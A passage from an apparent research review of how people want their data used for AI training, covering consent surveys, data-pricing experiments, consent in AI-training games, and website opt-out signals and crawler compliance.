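- the purpose (eight, including training future AI models, fighting terrorism and personalising advertising)
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether anyone had asked the user for consent, only informed them, or neither
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether software had removed identifying details

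Not telling people lowered the appropriateness rating by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving the identifying details in lowered it by 2.0 points, and leaving the conversations linked to a name lowered it by 1.4. The recipient, purpose, location and topic had no detectable effect. Sharing the logs to train future models received almost the same rating as sharing them to improve the user experience.

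Tran and colleagues stress informed consent, but their results suggest that being informed matters more than being asked. Informing people without asking for consent produced ratings within 0.4 points of asking for it, a difference well within chance. These users disliked the sharing under any terms on the list, and none of the safeguards changed their ratings much. The scenario with a hospital, consent, anonymity and no identifying details scored about 41, below the midpoint of the scale, and removing all three safeguards lowers the score to about 34.

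*Public Preferences for Digital Health Data Sharing* (Biasiotto, Viberg Johansson and colleagues, 2023) reports a much stronger effect of notice. In the study, 5,015 people in 12 European countries each accepted or refused 16 situations in which somebody would share their health information. The situations varied in who had collected the data, who would use them, the reason, what the person was told or asked, and whether a committee reviewed the transfer. Four of the countries come from the earlier study by Viberg Johansson and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent. The researchers fitted a latent class model, a logit model that also sorts people into groups with similar choices, and found four groups. Information and consent weighed most in three of them, which together hold 61% of the respondents.

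The published coefficients allow a rough calculation of what that means for acceptance. Take health data that a doctor or hospital collected and that an academic project would use to evaluate quality, with a committee to review the transfer and the use. The logit formula, applied to each group and weighted by its size, predicts these shares of people who would agree:

| What the person is told or asked | Predicted acceptance |
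|---|---|
| Informed and asked for consent | 70% |
| Informed and able to opt out | 68% |
| Only informed | 55% |
| Not informed | 38% |

In the health experiment, respondents favored opting out almost as much as opting in. Preferences differed by region. A majority of northern Europeans preferred notice with an opt-out, while every group in central Europe preferred to give consent. Creators in the British consultation overwhelmingly rejected an opt-out, but it worked differently. In the experiment, someone tells each person about the use and offers the opt-out at the same time. Under the British proposal, rights holders would have had to reserve their rights themselves, work by work, often without knowing who was copying.

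### Payment in the choices and in the rankings

Choice experiments and direct questions differ most in their results on payment. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Public preferences for health data sharing governance*, asked 1,481 Chinese adults to make five choices, each between two health-data schemes, with no option to refuse. A reward of 50 yuan raised a scheme's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points over no reward, and points that people could spend on health services raised it by 13, while a certificate of thanks made no difference.

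Those averages combine effects that differed by kind of data. For routine records such as test results, health points added 24 points and a certificate added 6. For sensitive records, such as genetic data or psychiatric history, health points subtracted 3 and a certificate subtracted 11, while cash still added 8. Strong protection, meaning a right to withdraw, a confirmation before every use and outside audits, added 22 points for sensitive data and had no detectable effect for routine data. Li and colleagues suggest that people may read a reward for sensitive data as a sign of hidden risk, though they did not measure this. Their sample was mostly young and urban, and 91% had a degree.

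*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad et al., 2026) studies a case in which AI developers need personal data for a purpose most people would support. To check whether a hiring algorithm discriminates, an auditor has to know the applicants' ethnicity or gender. The EU's AI Act allows companies to process such data for this purpose under strict safeguards. One safeguard is to split each answer in two. A trusted outsider takes the coded answer x and a secret random number r, and produces x + r and x − r. The hiring company keeps one of these numbers and the outsider keeps the other. Neither number alone reveals x, but their average is x, and cryptographic methods let the two parties compute hiring rates for each group without anyone seeing any individual's answer.

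The researchers recruited 833 job seekers in Europe and analysed the answers of 795. Each made five choices between two versions of this scheme or "none of these", and later ranked the seven attributes directly. To compare attributes, the researchers took the gap in utility between each attribute's best and worst level, and expressed it as a share of the total:

| Attribute | Weight in the choices | Weight in the direct ranking |
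|---|---|---|
| Payment (none, 1 or 5 dollars) | 23.6% | 7.8% |
| Fairness goal | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| Privacy protection | 15.1% | 19.1% |
| Kind of information collected | 10.8% | 17.6% |

Participants chose as if payment mattered most, but then ranked it near the bottom. The researchers call the weights from the choices "revealed", but the choices had no consequences, so both the weights and the rankings are stated preferences. The gap between them may still be real, since people may not like to admit that a few dollars swayed them, or may not have noticed. But the weights also depend on the levels offered. Participants earned 2 euros for the whole survey, so a 5-dollar gift card was large by comparison. Had the choice been between no money and 50 cents, payment would surely have weighed less. An attribute with more levels is also more likely to show a wide gap between levels by chance, which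 may help explain why the place of storage, with four levels, came second at 20.3%.

Participants in He and colleagues' study rated it more acceptable to use their data to develop and evaluate hiring systems (79 out of 100) than only to evaluate them (72). The researchers guess that participants may have felt the data would do more good that way. The result suggests that people do not object to training as such when they can see a benefit, though the benefit is unusually direct for job seekers who worry about biased hiring.

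### Why recipient and purpose matter in some studies and not in others

Many of the writers interviewed would ask less of a non-profit than of a company. Tran and colleagues did not detect this difference among ChatGPT users, but most of the health experiments do show it. In one of these, an Australian study by Varhol, Norman and colleagues (2023) titled *Public preference on sharing health data to inform research*, 1,003 people each accepted or refused twelve offers. The study's coefficients imply that replacing university researchers with private companies lowers predicted acceptance from about 71% to 52%.

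| Study | People and data | Does the recipient matter? | Does the purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | 300 American ChatGPT users, chat logs | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Varhol and colleagues | 1,003 Australians, health records | Yes, strong dislike of private companies | No, public and personal benefit rate the same |
| Biasiotto and colleagues | 5,015 Europeans, health data | Yes for three groups, no for the fourth (24% of people) | Yes, all groups dislike marketing |
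| Li and colleagues | 1,481 Chinese adults, health data | Yes, but the direction depends on sensitivity | Yes, people avoid individual diagnosis |
| He and colleagues | 795 European job seekers, sensitive personal data | Yes, research centres rate above companies | Slightly, and wider use rates higher |

Some of the entries support narrower conclusions than they seem to. Li and colleagues offered only a public hospital and a government-affiliated agency, with no companies. Some of their respondents may also have taken "individual diagnosis" to mean ordinary care. Varhol and colleagues compared two purposes that both sound benign, so their study doesn't show that Australians would accept advertising as readily.

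Differences between the populations probably explain little. The job seekers surveyed by He and colleagues were also mostly young people from an online panel, and they gave commercial companies 57 out of 100 as a place to store their data and research centres 77. Nationality could still be a factor, because only Tran and colleagues surveyed Americans. Their participants had also all chosen to type their thoughts into a big tech company's product, so they may mind such companies less than other people do.

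The kind of data is a more plausible explanation. Health records have customary recipients, such as doctors and health authorities, and people have had a long time to form views about them. Chat logs have none, and it is not obvious why a hospital should receive someone's questions about a spreadsheet. The average effect of "hospital" could also be near zero if users welcome a hospital receiving their health questions but resent it receiving their legal ones. Tran and colleagues estimated the effects of recipient and topic separately and did not report whether the effect of a recipient depended on the topic, but others could check this in their published data.

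The vignettes look like a large part of the answer. Participants read thirty similar paragraphs with seven changing details each, which is more than Brauner would recommend. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made people spend at least five seconds on each vignette, but they dropped the rule because it noticeably lengthened the survey and annoyed participants. The added length suggests that many people had been spending less than five seconds, which is not enough to take in seven details.

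Inattention shrinks every effect, and small effects then become undetectable. In the European scenario above, where 70% would accept, giving the data to a technology company instead of the academic project lowers acceptance by about 5 points, changing the purpose to marketing lowers it by about 14, and not telling people lowers it by 32. Among the ChatGPT users, not telling people lowered acceptance by only 4.2 points. If the effects of recipient and purpose shrank in the same proportion, a technology company would lower acceptance by about 0.7 points and marketing by about 1.8. The standard errors for recipients and purposes in the chatbot study are around 1.1 points, so neither effect would have been large enough to detect. Tran and colleagues warn that they were more likely to miss real effects than to report false ones.

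On this reading, the two studies agree more than their headline findings suggest, since both rank notice first and the recipient well below it. The study in which the recipient mattered most, by Varhol and colleagues, did not include consent among its attributes. People who do not know whether anyone will ask them may judge a request by who is making it, and pay less attention to that once they know they can refuse. None of the experiments here varied the list of attributes to test this, but it would explain why the recipient seems to matter much more in some surveys than in others. It would also mean that adding one attribute to a survey can make another look less important.

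### What a choice experiment can miss

Respondents can only react to the conditions on the list. A conjoint survey with no attribute for the age of the work would miss the wish to withhold recent work, which came up in the interviews with writers. Focus groups reduce the risk of omitting such a condition. Software can now suggest attributes too, but Brauner, whose own platform includes that feature, insists that researchers should not adopt the suggestions without a basis in theory and earlier work. Respondents may also overlook conditions that are listed. Some people look at only one or two rows of the usual table of features, and researchers cannot easily tell whether they were indifferent to the other conditions or did not read them.

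Participants in these studies also did not actually sell photos or release medical records. Hypothetical bias, the difference between such answers and choices with real consequences, could push the results in either direction. Respondents lose nothing by turning down a hypothetical sum of money, and researchers can promise strong protection without having to provide it. Participants had to take that promise as true, but a creator who doubts that a developer will keep to non-commercial use would pay less for that condition in practice than the 200 dollars in the example.

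Among the Australians, 26.5% accepted all twelve offers and 8.1% refused all twelve, so the answers of more than a third did not show which conditions mattered to them. A study that forces a choice between two offers cannot identify people who would refuse both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their forced choices cannot show how many people would take part in any scheme, and the same limitation applies to the choices between copyright contracts.

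Averages also mix people who want opposite things, and an AMCE can then point the wrong way for most of them. Suppose that, of 100 illustrators, 40 care so much about credit that they always take the offer that includes it. The other 60 would rather stay anonymous, but only a little. They choose by payment, then by the rule on use, and they let credit decide only when the offers are otherwise the same. Consider the pairs in which one offer gives credit and the other does not. The 40 pick the credited offer every time. For the 60, payment or use differs in three quarters of these pairs, and the credited offer then wins half the time by chance. In the remaining quarter they pick anonymity. So they choose the credited offer in 37.5% of the pairs, and the group as a whole chooses it in

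0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 37.5% = 62.5%

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of credit is +12.5 points, although 60 of the 100 illustrators would prefer an offer without it, other things being equal. The estimate is correct as an average of choices, because the 40 who want credit feel more strongly about it, so it changes more of their choices. A developer who must write one licence for everybody might reasonably include credit, but one who can let each illustrator choose whether to be credited doesn't need the average.

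Something similar may have happened in the Chinese data. Strong protection had a modest average effect of 8 points, but when Li and colleagues sorted respondents into three groups, about half responded to it very positively, 29% negatively, and the rest hardly at all. People seem unlikely to want weaker protection for its own sake, although some may find it a nuisance to confirm every use. The grouping is also unreliable, because each person made only five choices and only nine of 50 runs produced the same three groups.

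## Experiments with payment or a real decision at stake

Participants in the conjoint surveys did not sell anything, so a careless answer had no consequences for them. Some researchers do attach consequences to the answers. They pay people for their data, ask several questions and carry out one of the answers at random, or ask people to release files that already exist. Participants may answer just as seriously if they only believe the consequences are real, and one of the largest experiments relied on this.

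### How to make the honest price the best one

Asking someone directly for her willingness to accept, the lowest payment she would agree to, gives her a reason to overstate it. A seller who would take 1.20 dollars may say 5 in case the buyer pays it. In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak removed this incentive with the procedure now known as the BDM mechanism. The seller names her minimum, and then a price is drawn at random. If the drawn price is at least her minimum, she sells at the drawn price. Otherwise, she keeps her data and receives no payment.

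Suppose her true minimum is $1.20. The table shows her outcome if she names that price, a higher one or a lower one.

| Price drawn | She names 1.20 | She names 1.50 | She names 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No sale | No sale | Sells, 0.20 worse off |
| 1.40 | Sells, 0.20 better off | No sale | Sells, 0.20 better off |
| 1.80 | Sells, 0.60 better off | Sells, 0.60 better off | Sells, 0.60 better off |

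If she names 1.50, she misses a sale she would have wanted whenever the draw falls between 1.20 and 1.50. If she names 0.80, she has to sell at a loss whenever the draw falls between 0.80 and 1.20. She can never raise her payment by naming a different price, because the draw sets the payment and her answer decides only whether she sells.

The penalty for a wrong answer is small, though. If every price from $0 to $2 is equally likely, she gains 16 cents on average by naming her true value of $1.20, 13.75 cents by naming $1.50 and 12 cents by naming $0.80. A difference of a few cents may not make people think hard about what their data is worth to them.

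The procedure also confuses people. Wu (2025), in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, points out that they easily mix up the lowest price they would accept with any price they would accept, and that hardly anyone has sold data before. Wu therefore replaced the open question with a list of five prices that people could accept or reject one by one.

### Selling an X archive

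Users of X, formerly Twitter, can download everything the company holds on their account as a single file. In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people would sell that file. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 Americans from Prolific, a paid survey site. Everyone received $1.10 for taking part.

In the first experiment, a control group decided whether to donate their archives to university researchers for free. The other participants could sell theirs, either to one research team or on a marketplace where many researchers could each buy a copy. The computer drew an offer from a range of $0.25 to $1 or $1 to $1.75, depending on the group, and participants knew the range before naming their minimum price. On the marketplace, the sale also required at least 25 buyers willing to pay the seller's price.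 A software tool would remove direct messages, phone numbers and other sensitive data before the archives were shared.

Any offer of money raised willingness to share data by 12 to 25 percentage points compared with donation, depending on the group. Participants were 6.8 points more likely to sell on the marketplace than to a single buyer. The higher range of prices did not attract more sellers to the marketplace. About 64% of marketplace participants named a price inside the suggested range. Alizadeh and Gilardi contrast this with the 5 to 10 dollars that earlier studies had offered for such data.

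Alizadeh and Gilardi's second experiment used only the marketplace and varied the buyer and the privacy tool. Neither had a statistically significant effect. Participants were 5.5 points more willing to sell to university researchers than to private companies, but the margin of error runs from about 1 point in the companies' favour to 12 points in the researchers', so a moderate preference for researchers remains quite possible. The companies were small or medium-sized, and the instructions said that the marketplace did not admit firms like Google and OpenAI, so the experiment did not test the buyers that matter most for AI training.

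#### What the prices mean

The marketplace did not exist, and no data changed hands. The instructions said that it had launched two weeks earlier and already had offers, and Alizadeh and Gilardi told participants the truth only at the end. The consent form had warned that some of the information might not reflect reality, so alert participants may have treated the choice as hypothetical. Participants also didn't have to download the file, run the tool and upload the result, and some willing sellers would surely have given up during these steps.

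The low prices might save buyers money, but they also don't mean that sellers agreed to give up their archives for a few coins. Each marketplace seller named a price per buyer. In one worked example in the instructions, a seller asked 60 cents, found 30 buyers and earned 18 dollars. Even the lowest price in the range, 25 cents, would have brought in at least 6.25 dollars from 25 buyers.

The payment rule was also inconsistent. The instructions for a single buyer said the seller would receive the drawn amount, as BDM requires, but in their worked example she received only the price she had named. Under that rule, a seller can expect to earn more by naming a price above her true minimum. The seller with a true minimum of 1.20 dollars and a draw between 0 and 2 would do best to ask for 1.60. On the marketplace, she would also have to guess how many buyers she would lose by asking for more. Participants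 who followed the examples had a reason to name the price they thought would earn them the most, which was not necessarily the lowest they would accept.

The suggested range may also have anchored the answers. Participants who did not know what their archive was worth could take the range of 25 cents to a dollar as a hint, and they knew that a higher price could not succeed. Alizadeh and Gilardi found no significant difference between the prices people named under the two ranges, but this does not rule out anchoring. The standard errors in their price regressions for the first experiment run into the hundreds, probably because a few people typed in very large sums, so the regressions could not detect a shift of 50 cents.

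The results on willingness are more reliable than those on price because randomly assigned groups gave different answers to a simple yes-or-no question. They show that small payments attract people who would not donate, at least among people who already answer surveys for about a dollar.

Another 33% refused in the first experiment, and up to 38% refused in the second. Most of them wanted to know exactly who would use the data and for what purpose, and at least 40% were unsure what their archive contained.

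### When the recipient can resell

In Wu's experiment, run in 2019 and 2020, 1,188 people who had registered with a laboratory at Cornell University filled in a 50-item personality questionnaire. Each then saw a page with their scores for traits such as extraversion and emotional stability, alongside their name or email address. They learned only after seeing this profile that they could actually sell it to strangers in the same study.

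Each person made four decisions under different conditions, in random order. For each, they picked the lowest price they would accept from a list of prices from 1 cent to $2.99, or refused every price. The computer chose one decision at random to put into effect. Participants learned the outcome at the end of the survey and received their payment by email a week later.

| What the participant knew | Refused every price |
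|---|---|
| One person would receive the profile | 21% |
| Thirty people would receive it | 29% |
| One person would receive it and could make money from it | 37% |
| One person would receive it and could sell it to a third party | 39% to 42% |

People minded having 30 recipients less than having one who could resell their profile, so a fear of more people seeing it does not seem to explain the refusals. The aversion persisted in a version where Wu specified that the third party was another participant in the study. Those who still agreed to sell asked on average 39 cents more when the recipient could resell. Wu suggests that people may find it unfair for someone else to profit from their data, or may feel that they still own it after the sale.

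The usual conditions of consent, credit and compensation do not cover resale. When Reddit licensed its users' posts to AI developers, the users were in much the same position as Wu's participants, except that nobody offered them a price.

Part of the effect of allowing resale comes from comparing the offers. Among people making their first decision, who had seen no other offer, about 25% refused to share with a single recipient and 34% refused when that recipient could resell the data. This gap is roughly half the one in the full results, and it is too close to the effect of sharing with 30 recipients to tell the two effects apart. Wu reasonably argues that people need a comparison to judge an unfamiliar offer, but acknowledges that they may have guessed what the experiment was about after seeing two or three versions. In ordinary life, contributors usually see one set of terms, so the smaller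 gap is probably the better guide to how they would react.

The price list stopped at 2.99 dollars, so the people who refused include both those who would never sell and those who wanted 7 dollars. Wu kept the maximum low because people might not have believed much higher prices, and higher prices would also have suggested a higher value.

### A known risk and a vague one

Contributors rarely know how likely it is that somebody will misuse their data. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this uncertainty through an online shopping experiment with 610 people playing for real money. Participants could use an AI assistant that drew on their personal data to pick better products for them, but they risked a leak to a pricing algorithm, which would then offer them a smaller share of a 2-dollar pot. A comparison group faced a random surcharge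 of the same size and likelihood. Any difference between the groups would therefore reflect how people felt about the leak rather than the money they stood to lose.

When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the assistant, as many as in the comparison group. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak deterred significantly more people than the threat of a surcharge. A vague clause saying that a company "may share" data could therefore deter people who would have accepted a stated risk.

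Erlei and colleagues then used BDM in reverse, to learn how much people would pay for a label revealing whether an AI system handled data safely. On average, people bid more than the label could save them. The researchers interpret this as strong demand for transparency, but some of the excess may come from the confusion Wu describes, since a buyer who misunderstands the procedure can easily overbid.

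### Consent without reading

Other experiments gave people a choice about AI training itself. Treiman, Ho and Kool, at Washington University in St. Louis, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and a second player accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but many people turn down offers they think are unfair.

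The team's earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, compared people who knew that an AI system would learn from their decisions with people who did not. WashU's own account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), covers five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people playing for 1 to 6 dollars. Players who thought they were training an AI insisted on a fair share more often, even when it cost them money. In effect, they were paying to influence what the model learned, and a survey about payment and credit would miss that motive.

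Those participants had no say in whether the training happened. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) added that choice. In the first of two experiments, the researchers varied whether players could opt into the training and whether they could read how their decisions would train an AI that future participants would meet. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. Players who opted in without reading behaved like those who knew nothing about the training, while players who read it rejected more unfair offers.

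In the second experiment, the team compared a short explanation with a detailed one. Reading times and changes in behaviour were similar, so a company gains little by writing a longer notice.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that information changes the data only when people engage with it. But players chose whether to read the notice, and those who read it may care more about fairness. An experiment that made a random half of the players read it could separate the effect of reading from this difference between players.

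A high opt-in rate is still weak evidence that people gave informed agreement. In the vignettes about chatbot logs, ChatGPT users rated sharing as more appropriate when somebody had told them about it. But most players in the ultimatum game skipped an actual chance to find out more. They may have trusted the researchers, or thought their moves in a game for a few dollars were hardly worth protecting.

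### Releasing one's own photographs

For *AccessShare*, Kamikubo, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues (2024) had ten blind people in the United States wear smartglasses at home and photograph objects, such as bags of snacks, to teach a program to recognise them. Each participant took about 222 photographs. The team then asked participants whether it could release their photographs in a public AI dataset. It paid them 15 dollars an hour for their time and nothing for the photographs.

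The participants could not look through their own pictures, so the researchers built a web page that described each one automatically, noting for instance whether it was blurred or showed a face. Four people finally agreed to share everything, three shared part and three refused. Their reasons varied a good deal:

- One refused because nobody could say how others would use the photographs.
- One refused because the automatic descriptions were too unreliable for an informed decision.
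- One had leaned towards sharing, then learned that family pictures on the wall appeared in every photograph, and refused.
- Two had agreed to share everything, then held back the photographs showing other people's faces after the researchers pointed them out.
- One held back photographs that he thought were not good enough to be useful.

Several participants thus changed their minds when they learned what the data contained, but others did not. One man agreed after checking his pictures with a sighted relative, although about half of them showed recognisable faces. A consent form signed before the photography would not have recorded these responses. Asking for consent by email afterwards did not work well either, and participants preferred to answer aloud while talking to a researcher.

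*Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Lee and Kacorri, 2023) reports interviews with 13 participants at an earlier stage of the project, before they decided whether to share their data. Most supported sharing to improve technology but distrusted companies and worried about commercial use. In the actual decisions, the contents of the photographs mattered more, and only one refusal was based on what others might do with them. Ten people are too few to show how common any of these reasons is. They had also volunteered for a project on assistive technology and knew the researchers, so they were probably more willing than most people to share. One said that it would be foolish to take part and then withhold the data.

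### Pricing creative work

None of these experiments asked creators to price their own work for AI training. Participants sold or released social media archives, personality scores and pictures of groceries, which few of them would think of as their work. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) did study creators in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*. They observed how contributors to the photography site Unsplash behaved once their pictures became training data, but did not make them priced offers.

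An experiment of this kind need not cost much. Researchers could ask 500 illustrators for the lowest fee at which they would license a drawing for training, tell them that one in ten would have their answer carried out, and draw the prices from a range of 0 to 300 dollars. The licences would cost at most 50 × 300, or 15,000 dollars. Giving illustrators different ranges would show how much the range affects their answers, and an option to refuse at any price would identify those who do not want to sell at all.

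The harder part is finding a developer who will buy a licence, actually train on the drawings and keep to the terms. Without one, the illustrators would again be pricing a hypothetical licence. Novelists would be more difficult to include, since many could not sell a licence without their publisher's agreement.

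## Opt-out signals on websites

Website owners make decisions about AI training outside any study, and some refuse it by publishing a consent signal. Anyone can read these signals on millions of sites. However, someone other than the owner often sets the signal, so it may not record what the owner wanted. If every signal did, they would be a better guide to contributors' wishes than any experiment with a few hundred people.

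### How a site refuses

Most signals are in robots.txt, a plain text file that site owners have used since the 1990s. To keep out GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, an owner adds two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash stands for every page on the site. Compliance is voluntary. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that 94% of 12 million websites had a robots.txt file with at least one instruction, so nearly all of them had a place to put such a refusal.

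These lines let an owner specify who may fetch a page, but not for what purpose. This is a problem when one crawler serves two purposes. Google's crawler collects pages for its search engine, so a site that blocks it to avoid AI training may vanish from search results. Google therefore offers an extra name, Google-Extended, which belongs to no actual crawler. Owners can disallow it to ask Google not to train on their pages, and their pages stay in its search index.

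Newer protocols let owners describe the use itself. With the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDM stands for text and data mining), an owner declares a refusal in a separate file, in the header that the server sends with each page, or in a tag inside the page, and can attach a policy with further terms. Content Signals, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line to robots.txt:

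```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

An owner who publishes this line allows search but refuses training. In the five countries that Lawenda measured, robots.txt instructions and Content Signals were the main form of more than 93% of refusals, while the TDM protocol was the main form of less than 2%. Owners can't use robots.txt or Content Signals to set a fee, a credit or an end date, so an owner who would agree under certain conditions has to choose between yes and no.

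### The spread of refusals after 2023

Website owners began refusing AI use of their content in large numbers once AI companies announced names for their crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training datasets. They used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, sites that fully blocked at least one of the main AI organisations' crawlers held about 1% of the text in these datasets. By April 2024 they held 5% to 7%, and among the largest domains the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The increase was largest among news sites. These are shares of text, so one big newspaper counts for more than thousands of blogs.

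Website owners refused OpenAI's crawlers far more than any other company's. In the largest domains of one dataset, they had closed 25.9% of the text to OpenAI, 13.3% to Anthropic and 4.1% to Meta. The gap may exist because owners have to know a crawler's name to refuse it, and OpenAI's was the best known. That explanation is simpler than a preference among companies, like the one some writers expressed in interviews.

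Some site owners who had blocked AI crawlers later let them in. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, followed 40,455 consistently popular sites and found that 484 of them removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. These owners were apparently willing to allow crawling for a price. Another 79 sites explicitly invited GPTBot in, some of them online shops that may have hoped for customers. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new protocol, cites Cloudflare data in which GPTBot is both the AI crawler that owners most often disallow by name and the one they most often allow.

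### Who sets the signal

Lawenda's study is the largest attempt to find out who wrote the refusals. In October 2026 he collected signals from 3,445,751 reachable sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains. He counted a site as opting out if, for example, its robots.txt file barred a named AI crawler from the whole site or contained the signal ai-train=no. The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

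He then compared the files with the standard templates of companies that build or host websites, and looked for identical files on several sites. Vendor defaults, which are refusals the company includes unless the site owner changes the setting, accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, the line refusing AI training appeared on 23 between mid-August and mid-September 2026. So many shopkeepers are unlikely to have made the same decision about AI within a few weeks. Without this template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

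The effect of the default is plain when one compares the vendors' settings:

| Vendor | Who has to act | Share of the vendor's sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | Owner must switch the refusal off | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | Owner must switch the refusal off | 60% to 67% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Owner must switch the refusal on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
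| Squarespace (website builder) | Owner must switch the refusal on | 0.19% |

Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform or other intermediary sets on behalf of its users. Whether a platform refuses AI crawlers or leaves its shops open to them by writing no refusal, the shop owners have not made the decision. The European opt-out rule assumes that rights holders reserve their rights themselves, and Lawenda notes that the law has not settled whether a vendor's default counts as a reservation.

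Files that seemed individual made up 42% to 58% of opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany, but checks suggested that software, not the site owners, had generated 43% of these files. When Lawenda compared the files again, ignoring trivial differences such as the site's own address, only 0.23% to 0.44% of all sites had an opt-out that no other site shared.

#### Sites missing from the list

Lawenda took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that many AI developers use for training data. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so sites that block CCBot rarely appear in the archive or on lists made from it. Estimates of how many sites opt out are therefore likely to be too low when they are based on such lists.

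To check estimates based on the Common Crawl list, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, which publishes every registered name. Of the 7,787 he could reach, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so a list-based estimate misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs. Nearly all of the gap came from sites that named CCBot.

The random sample also weakens the case for delegated consent somewhat. Vendor defaults produced only 30% of its opt-outs and individual files produced 47%, whereas vendor defaults produced 71% of those on the Slovak list. Shoptet's template does not block CCBot, so its shops stay on the Slovak list, while sites whose owners block the crawler drop out. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but nobody can check it the same way because the Czech registry does not publish its names.

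The choice of sites changes the rate even more than the missing third does:

| Sites | Share that refuse |
|---|---|
| German sites on the Common Crawl list, 2026 (Lawenda) | 0.70% |
| Random sample of Slovak sites, 2026 (Lawenda) | 4.30% |
| Sites always among the world's 5,000 most popular, 2024 (Liu and colleagues) | 12% to 14% |
| German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 2026 (Lawenda) | 31.3% |

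Popular sites have more to sell and more staff to edit a robots.txt file. A headline such as "a third of websites refuse AI training" could be accurate for the 131 sites in the last row but overstate the share among German websites in general by a factor of more than forty.

### Artists who want to block crawlers

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, 87% of whom earned money from it. More than 97% wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites. Most had already responded to AI, for example by posting less work or running their pictures through Glaze, a program that alters images to make an artist's style harder for a model to learn.

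Hardly any had used robots.txt, for several reasons:

- 119 of the 203 had never heard of it.
- Of the 38 who had heard of it and kept a personal website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how.
- Nine of the 38 had no control over the file, which their hosting company wrote.
- Five could edit the file on their own site, but also posted on other platforms where they could not.

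In a survey, 75% of artists who had just learned about robots.txt said they would probably use it. *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use* (Hingle, 2026) understates the demand the survey found by presenting this figure as the share of all professional artists who want to block crawlers.

Liu and colleagues then examined 1,182 artists' personal websites, taken from the directories of two American artists' associations. None of the artists on the paid version of Wix, a website builder, had edited their robots.txt file, and the researchers themselves found its editing page confusing. Squarespace offers a single switch to block AI crawlers, and 49 of the 293 artists using Squarespace (17%) had turned it on.

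The 97% and 17% figures are not directly comparable, because the people surveyed were not the people whose websites the team checked. The survey spread through artists' social circles and online groups, where opponents of AI may have been more likely to share it. Squarespace also explained little about what the switch did. Still, given the survey's evidence on awareness, ignorance explains most of the gap better than indifference does.

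In Lawenda's data, 0.19% of owners of ordinary Squarespace sites in central Europe had turned on the setting. The rate among the American artists was almost 90 times as high. The samples differ in country and date, but people who turn on a setting that is off by default do seem to be expressing a wish.

### Whether crawlers comply

Owners who expect crawlers to ignore a signal have less reason to set one, and 77% of the artists who were new to robots.txt doubted that AI companies would obey it. This was too pessimistic about the large companies' training crawlers. Liu and colleagues monitored two websites that disallowed AI crawlers for six months from September 2024. Of the nine AI crawlers that visited on their own, seven complied. Bytespider, from the Chinese company ByteDance, read the file and fetched the pages anyway. The fetcher ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file.

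Compliance was much worse among tools that fetch a page when a chatbot user asks about it. ChatGPT's own fetcher complied when the team tested it directly in November 2024, but 20 of 23 fetchers run by other companies for apps inside ChatGPT never requested robots.txt.

OpenAI's practice has since changed. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues tested the search tools that AI companies offer to software developers (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt before nearly all its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never did, and the company says in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person triggers these visits. The fetcher of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did not read the file either, and it identified itself as an ordinary web browser, so site owners could not refuse it by name. The test sites allowed all crawlers,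 so no fetcher disobeyed a refusal, but a fetcher that never reads the file could comply with a refusal only by chance.

Opting out can also come too late to keep a site's content out of chatbot answers. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and showed each visiting crawler different details, such as a different home town. When a chatbot repeated a detail, the team knew which crawler had supplied it. After two months they took half the sites offline and blocked all crawlers on the other half through robots.txt. Of the 18 chatbots that had returned details from the sites, 12 continued to return details from both the offline and the blocked sites. The crawlers may not have broken any rule, because much of the material came from copies that search engines had stored earlier. Ten of the 18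 chatbots drew on search engines' crawlers, so a site owner might have to leave web search altogether to stay out of their answers.

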